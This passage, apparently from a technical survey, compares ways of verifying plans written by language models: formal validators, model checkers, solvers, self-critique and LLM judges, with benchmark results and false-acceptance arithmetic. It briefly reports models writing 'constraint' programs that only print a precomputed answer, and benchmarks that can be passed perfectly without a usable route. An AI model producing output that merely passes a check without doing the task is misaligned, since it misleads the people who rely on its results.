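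An agent could not reliably infer some of TravelPlanner's commonsense rules from a request. In *Programming over Thinking*, Deik, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote out eight such rules, including that travel between cities happens on odd-numbered days, that a taxi holds four people, and that a larger group books several taxis. They gave the rules to every method they tested, which is fair within their study but makes the task much easier than the original. Karthikeyan, Dehlan and colleagues warn in *LRPLAN* that, partly for this reason, TravelPlanner scores from different set-ups are not directly comparable.

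### "As many friends as possible"

Every item on the checklist above concerns the plan in hand. The original goal of Meeting Planning, to meet as many friends as possible, also concerns all the other plans. If a valid plan $\pi$ meets $n(\pi)$ friends, the goal requires

$$n(\pi') \le n(\pi) \quad \text{for every valid plan } \pi'$$

One pass through the plan can't confirm that it includes as many friends as possible. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints) can look for a plan that includes one more friend and prove that none exists, but this may take as long as planning from scratch.

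*TRIP-PAL* (2024) calls this kind of problem over-subscription. No plan can achieve every goal, so the planner has to compare the usefulness of plans that achieve only some. A builder who needs a quick check can instead require the plan to meet at least a stated number of friends, which a verifier can confirm in a single pass. Leaving the goal out altogether is worse. The Meeting Planning constraints that Amonkar and colleagues list cover the starting point, travel times, availability and minimum meeting lengths, but not the number of friends, so a verifier that tested only these would accept a plan to meet one friend.

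### Who writes the constraints

A person can write the constraints once for each task, as code, and test them on plans known to be good or bad. This works well for rules that rarely change. The agent in *Blueprint First, Model Second* has its main commonsense rules in the program that runs it, and passed 35.56% of TravelPlanner's test requests, compared with 18.00% for *ATLAS*. The two systems differ in other ways, but most of the gain came on the commonsense constraints. People still leave constraints out, and everyone who reuses their code inherits the omission. *CRAFT* (2026) points out that travel benchmarks look up journey times in a table, so a system can get a perfect score without producing a route that someone could follow.

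Alternatively, a model can list the constraints in words for each instance, as the constraint agent in PlanGEN does. The list can include requirements that no programmer anticipated, and the user can read and correct it. But a program can't run the list, so the checker must also interpret it. The model may also omit or misread a constraint, or include something that isn't one. In Karthikeyan and colleagues' system, models work out rules for a task from at most ten examples marked pass or fail. One rule, not to mix a self-driven car with other transport, is a real TravelPlanner constraint. Another, to prefer the cheapest suitable accommodation, is good advice on a tight budget, but a verifier that enforced it would reject valid plans.

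A model can also translate the request into a formal language. In PDDL, the planning language that Corrêa and colleagues used in their tests, this takes two files. The domain file defines the actions, with their preconditions and effects, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that running a planner on both files will often expose a missing object or an incomplete initial state. The planner can't detect a file that is consistent but wrong. If the Blocksworld action for picking up a block lacks the precondition that the hand is empty, the planner may produce plans in which one hand holds three blocks, and these plans will be valid under the domain file.

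A model can produce well-formed specifications far more often than correct ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of GPT-4o on Planetarium, a benchmark that pairs English descriptions with PDDL problem files. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax, but only 24.8% matched the meaning of the reference. GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a syntax check would have missed most of the errors. According to *PDDLCoder* (2026), Planetarium covers only three classical domains and assumes a fixed domain file, so the test didn't include the errors a model can make when it has to define the actions itself.

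Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 programs that Qwen3 and GPT-5 wrote for everyday scheduling. They found that most semantic errors came from stating a constraint wrongly, for example by mistaking a start time for an end time. Leaving a constraint out was much less common. Feeding error messages back to the model fixed most programs that crashed or found no plan, but it couldn't help when a program returned a wrong plan, because there was no error message.

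That loop is also risky because it treats "no plan found" as a mistake to correct. This is reasonable on a benchmark where every instance has a solution, but the three-friend instance has no valid plan if the agent must meet everyone. Repeated requests for a revision could then lead the model to drop a constraint.

### A case study: checking plans with NuSMV

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured how translation affects a verifier's accuracy. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate plain-English problems and plans from PlanBench into a form that a program called NuSMV could check.

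The plan becomes a *Kripke structure*, a set of states with allowed transitions between them and a label on each state listing the facts that hold there. A counter steps through the actions in order, and each action changes the facts only if its preconditions hold. The goal becomes the formula $F(\text{goal})$ in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The formula $F\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at some step, and $G\varphi$ means that it holds at every step. NuSMV searches for a run of the plan that violates the goal formula, and if there is none, the plan counts as valid. If NuSMV can't parse the translation, the result is "unknown". For comparison, Ramani and colleagues asked the same models directly whether each plan was valid.

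| Method | Unknown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Recall if unknowns count as rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% | about 29% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% | about 87% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% | 67.99% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65% |

*Precision* is the share of accepted plans that are valid, and *recall* is the share of valid plans that the verifier accepts. Ramani and colleagues exclude unknowns from all three scores, but a working agent can't ignore them. If it rejects those plans to be safe, recall falls to the values in the last column, which are calculated from the published figures. GPT-4o's translations were poor even when NuSMV could read them. Verdicts based on them were right 52% of the time, whereas calling every one of those plans valid would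 have been right about 56% of the time.

Both models did better when they judged the plan directly than when they translated it for NuSMV, and judging it directly took only a third to a half of the time. NuSMV is exact, so the translation caused the worse results. Some of GPT-5's translations also passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

The formula itself is also too weak. $F(\text{goal})$ is true even if a later action undoes the goal. And because an action with an unmet precondition changes nothing, a plan can contain an illegal step and still pass. GPT-5's high precision suggests that few invalid plans in this test passed for either reason, but a careful specification would require every precondition to hold when its action is taken, and the goal to hold at the end. A person can at least find such a flaw by reading the formula, whereas GPT-5's direct verdict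 offers nothing comparable to inspect.

### Handing the problem to a solver

Once the constraints are in a formal language, a program can use them to find a plan as well as check one. In *Planning Anything with Rigor*, Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024) have a model state the goal, the decisions to make and the constraints, then write and run a program that optimises the plan. *CRAFT* distinguishes this from using the model only as a parser that fills in a form for an existing solver. A parser has less room for error, but it can't express a constraint that the form has no field for.

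Deik and colleagues' system, SCOPE, combines the two. From one example request and its answer, models identify which parameters define the possible plans (such as the cities and the length of each stay) and which restrict them (such as a fixed date). Models then write three functions. The first generates every possible plan, the second picks a plan that satisfies the constraints, and the third describes it in words. If the functions don't reproduce the example answer, the models rewrite them. For each new request, a model fills in only the parameters, and the code stays the same.

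With GPT-4o, SCOPE solved 93.1% of TravelPlanner requests, compared with 31.5% when the model reasoned in words, and was about 1.4 times cheaper and 4.7 times faster. On Meeting Planning, it scored 100%, compared with 47.4%. With GPT-5, a stronger model, the gap on TravelPlanner shrank to 2.4 points, from 91.5% without SCOPE to 93.9% with it. SCOPE's remaining errors came mostly from filling in wrong values. Trying every order is practical only for small instances. Fifteen friends can be met in over a trillion different orders, so larger instances need a solver that can rule out many orders at once.

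*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translation into PDDL stays accurate as instances grow, using Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. All three models scored 20% or less at 30 blocks when they wrote the plans themselves. When they wrote PDDL problem files instead, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every size up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a weaker model, fell to 30% at 100 blocks but scored 100% when it translated one sentence at a time.

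These descriptions stated every fact separately, so each sentence corresponded to a line of PDDL. People describe large problems more briefly, as in "there are 10,000 blocks, and the even-numbered ones are in one stack". Given such short descriptions, models often translated less accurately as instances grew. In a task about making sandwiches for children, Gemini 3 Flash still got 80% of files right for 300 children, but neither of the two stronger models could finish the files for 1,000. When asked instead to write a short Python program that prints the PDDL, the strongest models made no errors as the instances grew. Weaker models also improved, though a single mistake in a loop could put many children at the wrong table.

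Jiang and colleagues counted a translation as a successful plan if it matched the reference file, because the classical planner ran out of time on large instances. They also supplied the domain file, so the models never had to work out the rules. The results show that models can translate very large instances, but not that the whole system produces plans for them.

Amonkar and colleagues got much less favourable results on NATURAL PLAN and a set of logic puzzles. Reasoning models did worse when they wrote a program than when they answered directly in 12 of 16 model-task pairs, and ordinary models did so in 4 of 8. Models that wrote programs also still did worse on more complex instances. On the three harder tasks, their success rate on the fifth of instances with the most constraints was usually less than half their rate on the fifth with the fewest. Some programs contained no constraints,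 because the model had worked out an answer in its reasoning and written a program that printed it.

The difference is probably due to how much the model has to get right each time. Amonkar and colleagues asked for a new program for every instance and showed the model only the output format, whereas SCOPE writes its code once per task, tests it and reuses it. When Deik and colleagues removed the step that rewrites failing functions, GPT-4o's score on Trip Planning fell from 87.1% to zero. For recurring tasks, it therefore makes sense to formalise the rules once, test them thoroughly and let the model supply only the details of each instance.

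### When to keep the plan in words

A solver is less useful when the request is vague. "A relaxed weekend with good food" has no obvious formula, and a builder who invents one may optimize for the wrong goal. *TripScore* (2025) reports an experiment on 50 travel requests in which Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.6, did worse when the prompt encouraged it to write scripts than when the same model answered directly. *TripScore* concludes that ambiguous problems with several objectives are harder to program than to reason through. However, the agent wrote useful code in only seven of the 50 cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a solver would have done.

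The case for stating the rules in words has become stronger as models have improved, since GPT-5 with the rules in its prompt nearly matches SCOPE on TravelPlanner. A solver can still prove that no valid plan exists, and its constraints can also check plans from any other source. Many requests combine requirements that can go into code, such as the budget, opening hours and travel times, with the user's tastes, which the model can handle in words.

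## Choosing what will check the plan

Once an agent builder has the constraints, the next step is to choose a verifier that will apply them to each candidate.

Two rates describe how well a verifier works. The *false acceptance rate*, $f$, is the share of invalid candidates that it accepts. The *true acceptance rate*, $t$, is the share of valid candidates that it accepts. A sound verifier has $f = 0$, but so does one that rejects everything, so $t$ matters too. Many studies report only accuracy, which can be high even for a useless verifier.

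### The main options

| Verifier | How it decides | What it needs | Cost | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator, such as VAL | Applies formal rules to each action in turn | Rules, instance and plan in a formal language | Work to write the rules; almost nothing per plan | The first failed action and its missing preconditions |
| Simulator or tests | Runs the plan, or part of it, and compares the outcome with the goal | A program that imitates the environment, or a set of test cases | Work to build it; time for each run | What went wrong in that run, or which test failed |
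| Self-critique | The model that wrote the plan reads it and gives a verdict | A prompt, ideally with the rules | One or more model calls per plan | An explanation in words, which may be wrong |
| Second model as judge | Another model reads the plan and gives a verdict | A prompt and access to the other model | One or more calls at the other model's price | An explanation in words, which may be wrong |
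| Trained reward model | Gives a score based on patterns in its training examples | Many plans or steps with labels | Labels and training; usually one short call per plan | A number for the plan or for each step |

VAL is the standard program for checking plans in PDDL, and most planning competitions use it to judge entries. Its soundness depends on both its code and the rules it receives. Parts of PDDL are ambiguous, and optimisations in VAL's code make the code hard to compare with the language's definition. Some researchers have therefore used theorem provers to build more trustworthy validators.

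A simulator can catch problems that nobody wrote down as constraints. In the eight-friend instance, the only valid order has no spare time between 9:00 and 18:00, so a five-minute delay on any journey cuts into Gita's hour. A formal check with fixed travel times accepts this plan, but a simulator that varied the traffic would expose the risk. However, a simulator checks the plan only under the conditions it runs, just as a set of tests covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

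Language models are the easiest verifiers to set up, because they can read a plan and its constraints in plain language. Reward models take more preparation. *GNNVerifier* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a final answer, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Its own verifier treats a plan as a graph and scores the nodes, the edges and the whole graph, so a low score can point to a particular step or to the link between two steps. Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold, and raising the threshold lowers both $t$ and $f$.

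A sound verifier is also useful during training. Belcamino and colleagues used VAL to train their small planning model, rewarding it for valid plans rather than for text that resembled the reference answer.

### VAL on a short plan

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) includes a Blocksworld instance with five blocks. At the start, b5 is on b2, b2 on b1, b1 on b4, and b4 on the table. b3 is on the table by itself. The goal is to have b1 on b4, b2 on b5, and b3 on b2.

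The hand can hold one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if the block is *clear*, with nothing on top of it. Lifting a block off the table is called picking up, and lifting it off another block is called unstacking. The model's first plan had 12 actions, and a validator would check it as follows.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack b5 from b2 | b5 on b2, b5 clear, hand empty: true | Hand holds b5; b2 is clear |
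| 2 | Put down b5 | Hand holds b5: true | b5 on the table and clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Unstack b2 from b1 | b2 on b1, b2 clear, hand empty: true | Hand holds b2; b1 is clear |
| 4 | Put down b2 | Hand holds b2: true | b2 on the table and clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up b3 | b3 on the table, b3 clear, hand empty: true | Hand holds b3 |
| 6 | Stack b3 on b2 | Hand holds b3, b2 clear: true | b3 on b2; b2 no longer clear; hand empty |
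| 7 | Pick up b5 | b5 on the table, b5 clear, hand empty: true | Hand holds b5 |
| 8 | Stack b5 on b3 | Hand holds b5, b3 clear: true | b5 on b3; b3 no longer clear; hand empty |
| 9 | Pick up b2 | b2 on the table: true; hand empty: true; **b2 clear: false** | The check stops |

VAL reports the first failing step and its unsatisfied preconditions, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues describe. Here it would report that step 9 fails because b2 is not clear. This identifies exactly where the plan breaks, but not the decision that caused the failure. The mistake was putting b3 on b2 at step 6, before b2 was on b5.

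A planner that patches only the reported step can therefore fail again. In the published example, the model replaced step 9 with an action to unstack b3 from b2, which was impossible because b5 was by then on b3. Its third plan put b2 directly onto b5 and then b3 onto b2, reaching the goal in six actions, but then tried to pick up b1 from the table when b1 was on b4. The fourth plan was valid, although its last two actions only lifted b1 and put it back.

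### The case for an outside verifier

The best-known argument for having a program check plans comes from Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) at Arizona State University. In *Position*, they argue that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, but are very good at suggesting candidates. A language model uses about the same computation on its next token whether the question is easy or extremely hard, so they infer that it can't be doing reasoning that may require a long search. They also see no reason to expect useful criticism from a model whose training data contain correct answers but few corrections.

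Their proposal, called LLM-Modulo, surrounds the model with a group of critics:

1. The model proposes a candidate.
2. Where a critic needs a special format, a model translates the plan into it.
3. *Hard critics* check validity. VAL can be one, and so can a program that adds up the cost of a trip. *Soft critics* judge style and preferences, and may be language models.
4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

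The loop returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it. If the hard critics are sound and cover all the constraints, every plan it returns is valid. The model must still propose a valid plan at some point, or the loop will return nothing.

A builder who has formal rules may be better off with a classical planner, which Kambhampati and colleagues agree can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. But they argue that critics are easier to combine than planners. For example, a budget checker and a timetable checker can inspect the same trip without a common language for the whole problem. The researchers compare this to NASA's mission planning, in which each specialist certifies only that they have no objection from their own point of view.

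People help in this scheme by refining the rules once per task and clarifying the request once per instance, but they don't check each draft. Checking every draft would take time, and Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, also warns of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues. A person who knows the right answer can steer a model towards it through repeated prompts, then credit the model with finding it.

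Kambhampati also explains why self-critique may look better than it is. Many of the favourable reports concern tasks such as improving an essay, for which nobody can write a sound verifier, so it is hard to show when the model's criticism is wrong.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that, with VAL as critic and up to 15 rounds, the model solved 82% of Blocksworld instances and 70% of instances in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld under misleading names, because it rarely proposed a plausible plan. On TravelPlanner, critics raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score about sixfold, but only from 0.7% to around 4%.

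This argument's claim that language models can't plan is hard to reconcile with tests by Corrêa and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 of 360 instances. The point about fixed computation per token is also weaker now, since reasoning models write more tokens on longer problems. But the recommendation doesn't depend on either claim, because Gemini still failed on the other 115 instances.

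### Three jobs inside self-critique

Stechly and colleagues, from the same group, tested self-critique by separating three jobs: deciding whether an answer is right, explaining what is wrong with it, and using the explanation to write a better answer. In the full loop, GPT-4 did all three jobs for up to 15 rounds. They then replaced GPT-4's verdicts and explanations with those of a sound program, and finally removed the explanations.

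The experiments used 100 instances of each of four tasks: the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may have the same colour. A sound verifier was easy to build for each task, using an algebra library for the Game of 24, a short loop over the connections for graph colouring, and VAL for the two Blocksworld tasks.

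| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, says only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, names first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, 15 fresh guesses | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Sound verifier, 25 fresh guesses | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
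| GPT-4's false acceptance rate ($f$) | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4's true acceptance rate ($t$) | 79.3% | 4.2% | 84.5% | 2.9% |

Self-critique did worse than a single guess on three of the four tasks. The last two rows, from separate tests of GPT-4's verdicts, show why it did worst on graph colouring. GPT-4 accepted valid colourings slightly less often than invalid ones, so its verdicts were useless as evidence. When it rejected a correct colouring, the loop went on to later, usually worse guesses until time ran out. GPT-4's verdicts were 72.4% accurate, but rejecting every answer would have been 76.4% accurate.

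GPT-4 also gave poor explanations. In graph colouring it mentioned connections that did not exist, and in the planning tasks it was often wrong about whether a precondition held. When the researchers showed it only expressions that equal 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but labelled 79.1% as correct, so it rejected some expressions even after calculating that they equal 24.

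Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses and having a sound verifier pick a good one. Fresh guesses also use far fewer tokens than a long conversation, because the prompt doesn't grow with each round. Their results support this conclusion for three tasks but not for Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh guesses. Each task had 100 instances, so the 27-point gain is unlikely to be chance, though a gap of a few points easily could be. It is therefore worth passing VAL's error report back to the model, at least where the model understands the domain well enough to act on it.

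### Making the model check every action

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, got much better results from self-critique by giving the model explicit instructions for checking a plan. They supplied the formal definitions of the actions and instructed the model to find each action's preconditions, verify whether they held, and write out the resulting state. The model then classified the plan as correct, wrong, or not reaching the goal. It could revise a rejected plan up to ten times.

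This is roughly what a validator does, except that a language model does it in words and can still make mistakes. In the five-block example, the model correctly rejected step 9, but it also claimed that b2 was not on the table, when b2 was on the table with b3 on top of it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote and checked the plans in the main tests, and VAL judged the final answers. The researchers also ran the loop with VAL as the verifier. They call this the oracle, and it indicates how much a perfect check would have achieved. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the improvement from self-critique as a share of the oracle's improvement.

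| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Oracle | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, larger | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
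| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

(In Mini-Grid, a robot finds its way through rooms and needs keys to open some of them. The percentages have margins of two to four points, so the last column is rough.)

A majority vote over five separate critiques raised the Blocksworld score from 85.5% to 89.3%, only about two points below the oracle. Most of the model's errors as a verifier were false acceptances, and voting removes only those that a minority of the critiques make. On a validation set of 1,000 instances with three to seven blocks, voting raised success from 79.7% to 84.6% but increased the number of model calls from 6,300 to 14,000. Two critiques, with a tie counting as a rejection, did just as well with 12,200 calls.

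On the larger Logistics instances, with up to four cities and eight packages, self-critique raised success from 18.9% to only 32.8%, and even with VAL checking the plans instead, success was 38.8%. A better verifier would not have helped on most of these instances, because the model never wrote a valid plan for them.

### Why the experiments disagree

The two groups disagree less about Blocksworld than their conclusions suggest. Self-critique helped in both studies, by 15 points for GPT-4 and by 36 to 40 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The collapse that Stechly and colleagues report comes mainly from graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues did not test graph colouring or the Game of 24, so their results do not address the most damaging of the earlier findings.

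Where the tasks overlap, the prompt explains much of the difference. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critique prompt one after another on their validation set, where a first attempt succeeded about 56% of the time:

- With the full instructions and no solved examples, self-critique reached 79.5%.
- Without the definitions of the actions, it reached 74.4%.
- Without the three instructions as well, but with an order to verify each action, it reached 64.0%.
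- With only a general request to think through the plan and verify it, it reached 57.5%.

The general request, which is how many people would prompt a model to check its own work, gained almost nothing.

Bohnet and colleagues also tried the critique templates from Stechly and colleagues on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With instances in plain English, self-critique raised the success rate from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% when the model reasoned step by step. With the same instances in PDDL, the success rate rose from 40.3% to 47.3%, or from 39.2% to 65.0% with step-by-step reasoning. So the same model with similar prompts can appear either unable to criticise itself or quite good at it, depending on the problem's format.

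The PDDL result also weakens the practical case for this kind of self-critique. Anyone who can put formal definitions into a prompt can give them to VAL, which checks the plan exactly and with very little compute. Bohnet and colleagues object that a perfect verifier is unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest, which is a fair point about trips and meetings. But they tested self-critique on tasks that have such a verifier, and the gains were much smaller when the tasks were described in plain English, where self-critique would be most useful.

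The improvement also depends on the model. With the same method, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% on Blocksworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, improved modestly on Logistics but not on Blocksworld.

Longer plans should also be harder for a model to check, because it has to copy the state correctly from one action to the next. If it handled each action correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would check 10 actions without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 40 actions only about 67% of the time. The drop from 86% to 63% of the oracle's gain between the two Blocksworld sets fits this pattern, as does the weak result on harder Mini-Grid. However, some Mini-Grid loops also ended early because long descriptions reached the limit on prompt length.

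Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested a critic inside agents that act one step at a time. The critic was a separate call to the same model, with the same history as the agent and no way to look up the current state. On solvable instances, 66% of episodes with the critic ended with an illegal action, compared with 67% without it. Adding the critic multiplied token use by 1.8. It also increased the share of these episodes that ran out of steps from 0.6% to 15%, because each rejected proposal used up a step. The study appeared in October 2026 but deliberately used older models that don't reason at length, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its results don't establish what current models can do.

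The PlanBench measurements by Ramani and colleagues bear more directly on that question. When GPT-5 judged plans directly, its recall ($t$) was almost perfect, even at low reasoning effort. Its $f$ works out to about 0.5%, compared with about 3% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so it may go through the actions one by one without being told to, though the study did not examine this.

Language models can now verify plans on small, fully specified instances, but GPT-5 still accepted roughly one invalid plan in 200. An agent that checks many bad candidates will eventually accept one. The test plans also came from a prepared dataset and may be easier to judge than those a strong planner produces.

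### Hard problems and strong planners

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied how checking an answer depends on which model wrote it. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o solved 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, then each model judged answers from all of them. None of the problems involved planning, so the numbers don't carry over directly to plans, but there are good reasons to expect similar effects.

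They measured a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate across all the models. As problems got harder, $t$ fell steadily, while $f$ showed no clear trend. The verifiers' written reasoning suggests that $t$ fell because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the given one, so they rejected correct answers when their own solution was wrong. On the hard problems in this analysis, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

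This habit could be even more harmful in planning, where an instance may have many valid plans. A judge that compared a proposed itinerary with its own solution could reject the proposal even if it was valid. The instructions from Bohnet and colleagues should reduce this risk, because checking the preconditions of a given plan does not require solving the instance.

The strength of the model that wrote the answer had a larger effect on the false acceptance rate $f$. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

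Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the finished answer looks sound. A separate model that searched the answers for surface errors found fewer in those written by stronger models.

The running example has errors of both kinds. A weak planner might visit Joseph first and arrive at John's hours after he has left, which any reader would notice. A stronger planner might produce the table in which seven meetings fit but Hugo's ends 15 minutes too late. A short program would catch both mistakes equally easily, however convincing the plan looks.

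Upgrading the planner can therefore make a language model verifier worse, and an old measurement of $f$ may not apply to the new plans. The builder should repeat the measurement on candidates from the new planner, using a fair number of invalid ones. With 200 invalid candidates and a true $f$ of 5%, the estimate will usually fall between 2% and 8%.

Using a better verifier is only a partial solution. Models that were better at solving the problems were generally better at checking answers too, but the relationship depended on difficulty. It was strong for problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems verification accuracy, averaged over valid and invalid answers, levelled off at around 65%. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither caught many of the errors.

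A strong checker can sometimes make up for a smaller planner. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 once GPT-4o had filtered the answers from both. Zhou and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which models were particularly good at checking answers from a different model family. This is one reason to use a second model rather than self-critique, since a model that misread a closing time when it wrote the plan may well misread it again.

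### Judging travel plans

Language models have been least accurate as verifiers when the rules include unstated common sense. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* tested models from 2024 on a balanced set of valid and invalid plans from TravelPlanner. GPT-4o judged 45.5% of them correctly and DeepSeek-V2.5 48.9%, both slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. On fitness plans, which had fewer and simpler constraints, the same models scored 84% and 82%.

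If an agent can tell which of two plans is closer to being valid, it can keep the better one and work on that without needing a verdict on each. The study therefore tested how well the models could compare plans. For travel, the better plan was the one that satisfied a larger share of the constraints. GPT-4o picked the better of two travel plans 55% of the time and DeepSeek 58%, which is too unreliable to guide many decisions in a row.

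The study nevertheless concludes that models are much better at comparing plans than at solving the problems. The best support is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on course timetables, where it chose the better plan about 75% of the time on easy instances and 73% on hard ones. GPT-4o was close to 50% on the same comparisons, and a reward model the researchers trained for the purpose also did poorly. The study gives no travel results for Claude. Although Claude could often pick the better timetable, it was right about whether a timetable was feasible only 57% of the time on easy instances.

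These models are old, and GPT-5's results on PlanBench suggest that current ones would do better. But a stronger model would still have to guess the missing rules, which are part of the difficulty. In their own TravelPlanner experiment, Kambhampati and colleagues dealt with this by asking a language model, under light human supervision, which kinds of critic a travel plan needs. Models then wrote working code to check the hard constraints and several of the commonsense ones.

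## Working out what the verifier's mistakes cost

A user sees only the plans that the verifier accepts. How many of those are valid depends on the verifier's two rates, $t$ and $f$, and on how often the model writes a valid plan.

### The share of accepted plans that are valid

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of valid candidates and 10% of invalid ones ($t = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$). On instances with a pass rate of 0.6, 600 of every 1,000 candidates are valid, and the verifier accepts 540 of them. It also accepts 40 of the 400 invalid ones. So 540 of the 580 accepted candidates, or 93%, are valid.

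On harder instances, with a pass rate of 0.05, only 50 candidates in 1,000 are valid. The verifier accepts 45 of these, along with 95 of the 950 invalid ones, so only 45 of the 140 accepted plans are valid, or 32%. The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but on the hard instances it checks far more invalid plans, so it accepts two invalid plans for every valid one. A builder who tested it on easy instances would have good reason to trust it, but on the hard ones, where a good check matters most, it would mislead the agent.

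To find out how good a verifier needs to be, it is easier to work with odds. The check multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by $t/f$, which is 9 in this example:

$$\frac{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{invalid} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{t}{f}$$

At a pass rate of 0.05, the odds that a plan is valid start at 1 to 19. For 90% of accepted plans to be valid, the odds have to reach 9 to 1, so $t/f$ must be 171. With $t = 0.9$, $f$ must be about 0.5%. Raising $t$ instead hardly helps, since accepting every valid plan would only increase the valid share of accepted plans from 32% to 34%.

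| Pass rate | Valid share, $f$ = 10% | Valid share, $f$ = 2% | Valid share, $f$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 31% | 65% |

(All rows use $t = 0.9$.) When $f$ equals the pass rate and both are small, about half of the accepted plans are invalid. *Give Up to Get More* reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on mathematics, code and formal proofs. Its method of dividing attempts between inputs needs an $f$ well below the pass rate, and it lost nearly all of its benefit when $f$ was 5%.

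GPT-5's false acceptance rate on PlanBench, about 0.5%, would therefore be low enough for instances with a pass rate of 0.05. At a pass rate of 0.01, however, only about two-thirds of accepted plans would be valid. Both estimates assume that GPT-5 checks plans for such hard instances as accurately as it checked PlanBench's.

### More attempts don't raise the share

An agent can keep drawing new candidates until the verifier accepts one, but this doesn't make up for a mediocre check. The odds are the same after each rejection, so a plan accepted after many attempts is no more likely to be valid than one accepted on the first.

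To see this, let $a = pt$ be the chance that one attempt produces a valid plan that the verifier accepts, and $s = pt + (1-p)f$ the chance that it produces any plan that the verifier accepts. Success on the third attempt, for example, requires two rejections first. Adding up all the possibilities gives

$$a + (1-s)a + (1-s)^2a + \ldots = \frac{a}{s}$$

which is the share from the previous formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the version for an agent that makes at most $N$ attempts:

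$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the $N$ candidates. It approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the value of the formula can't exceed $a/s$. The same formula applies if the agent draws all $N$ candidates at once and picks one of the accepted ones at random. The formula assumes that attempts on an instance are independent.

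For the hard instances above, with $p = 0.05$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the formulas give:

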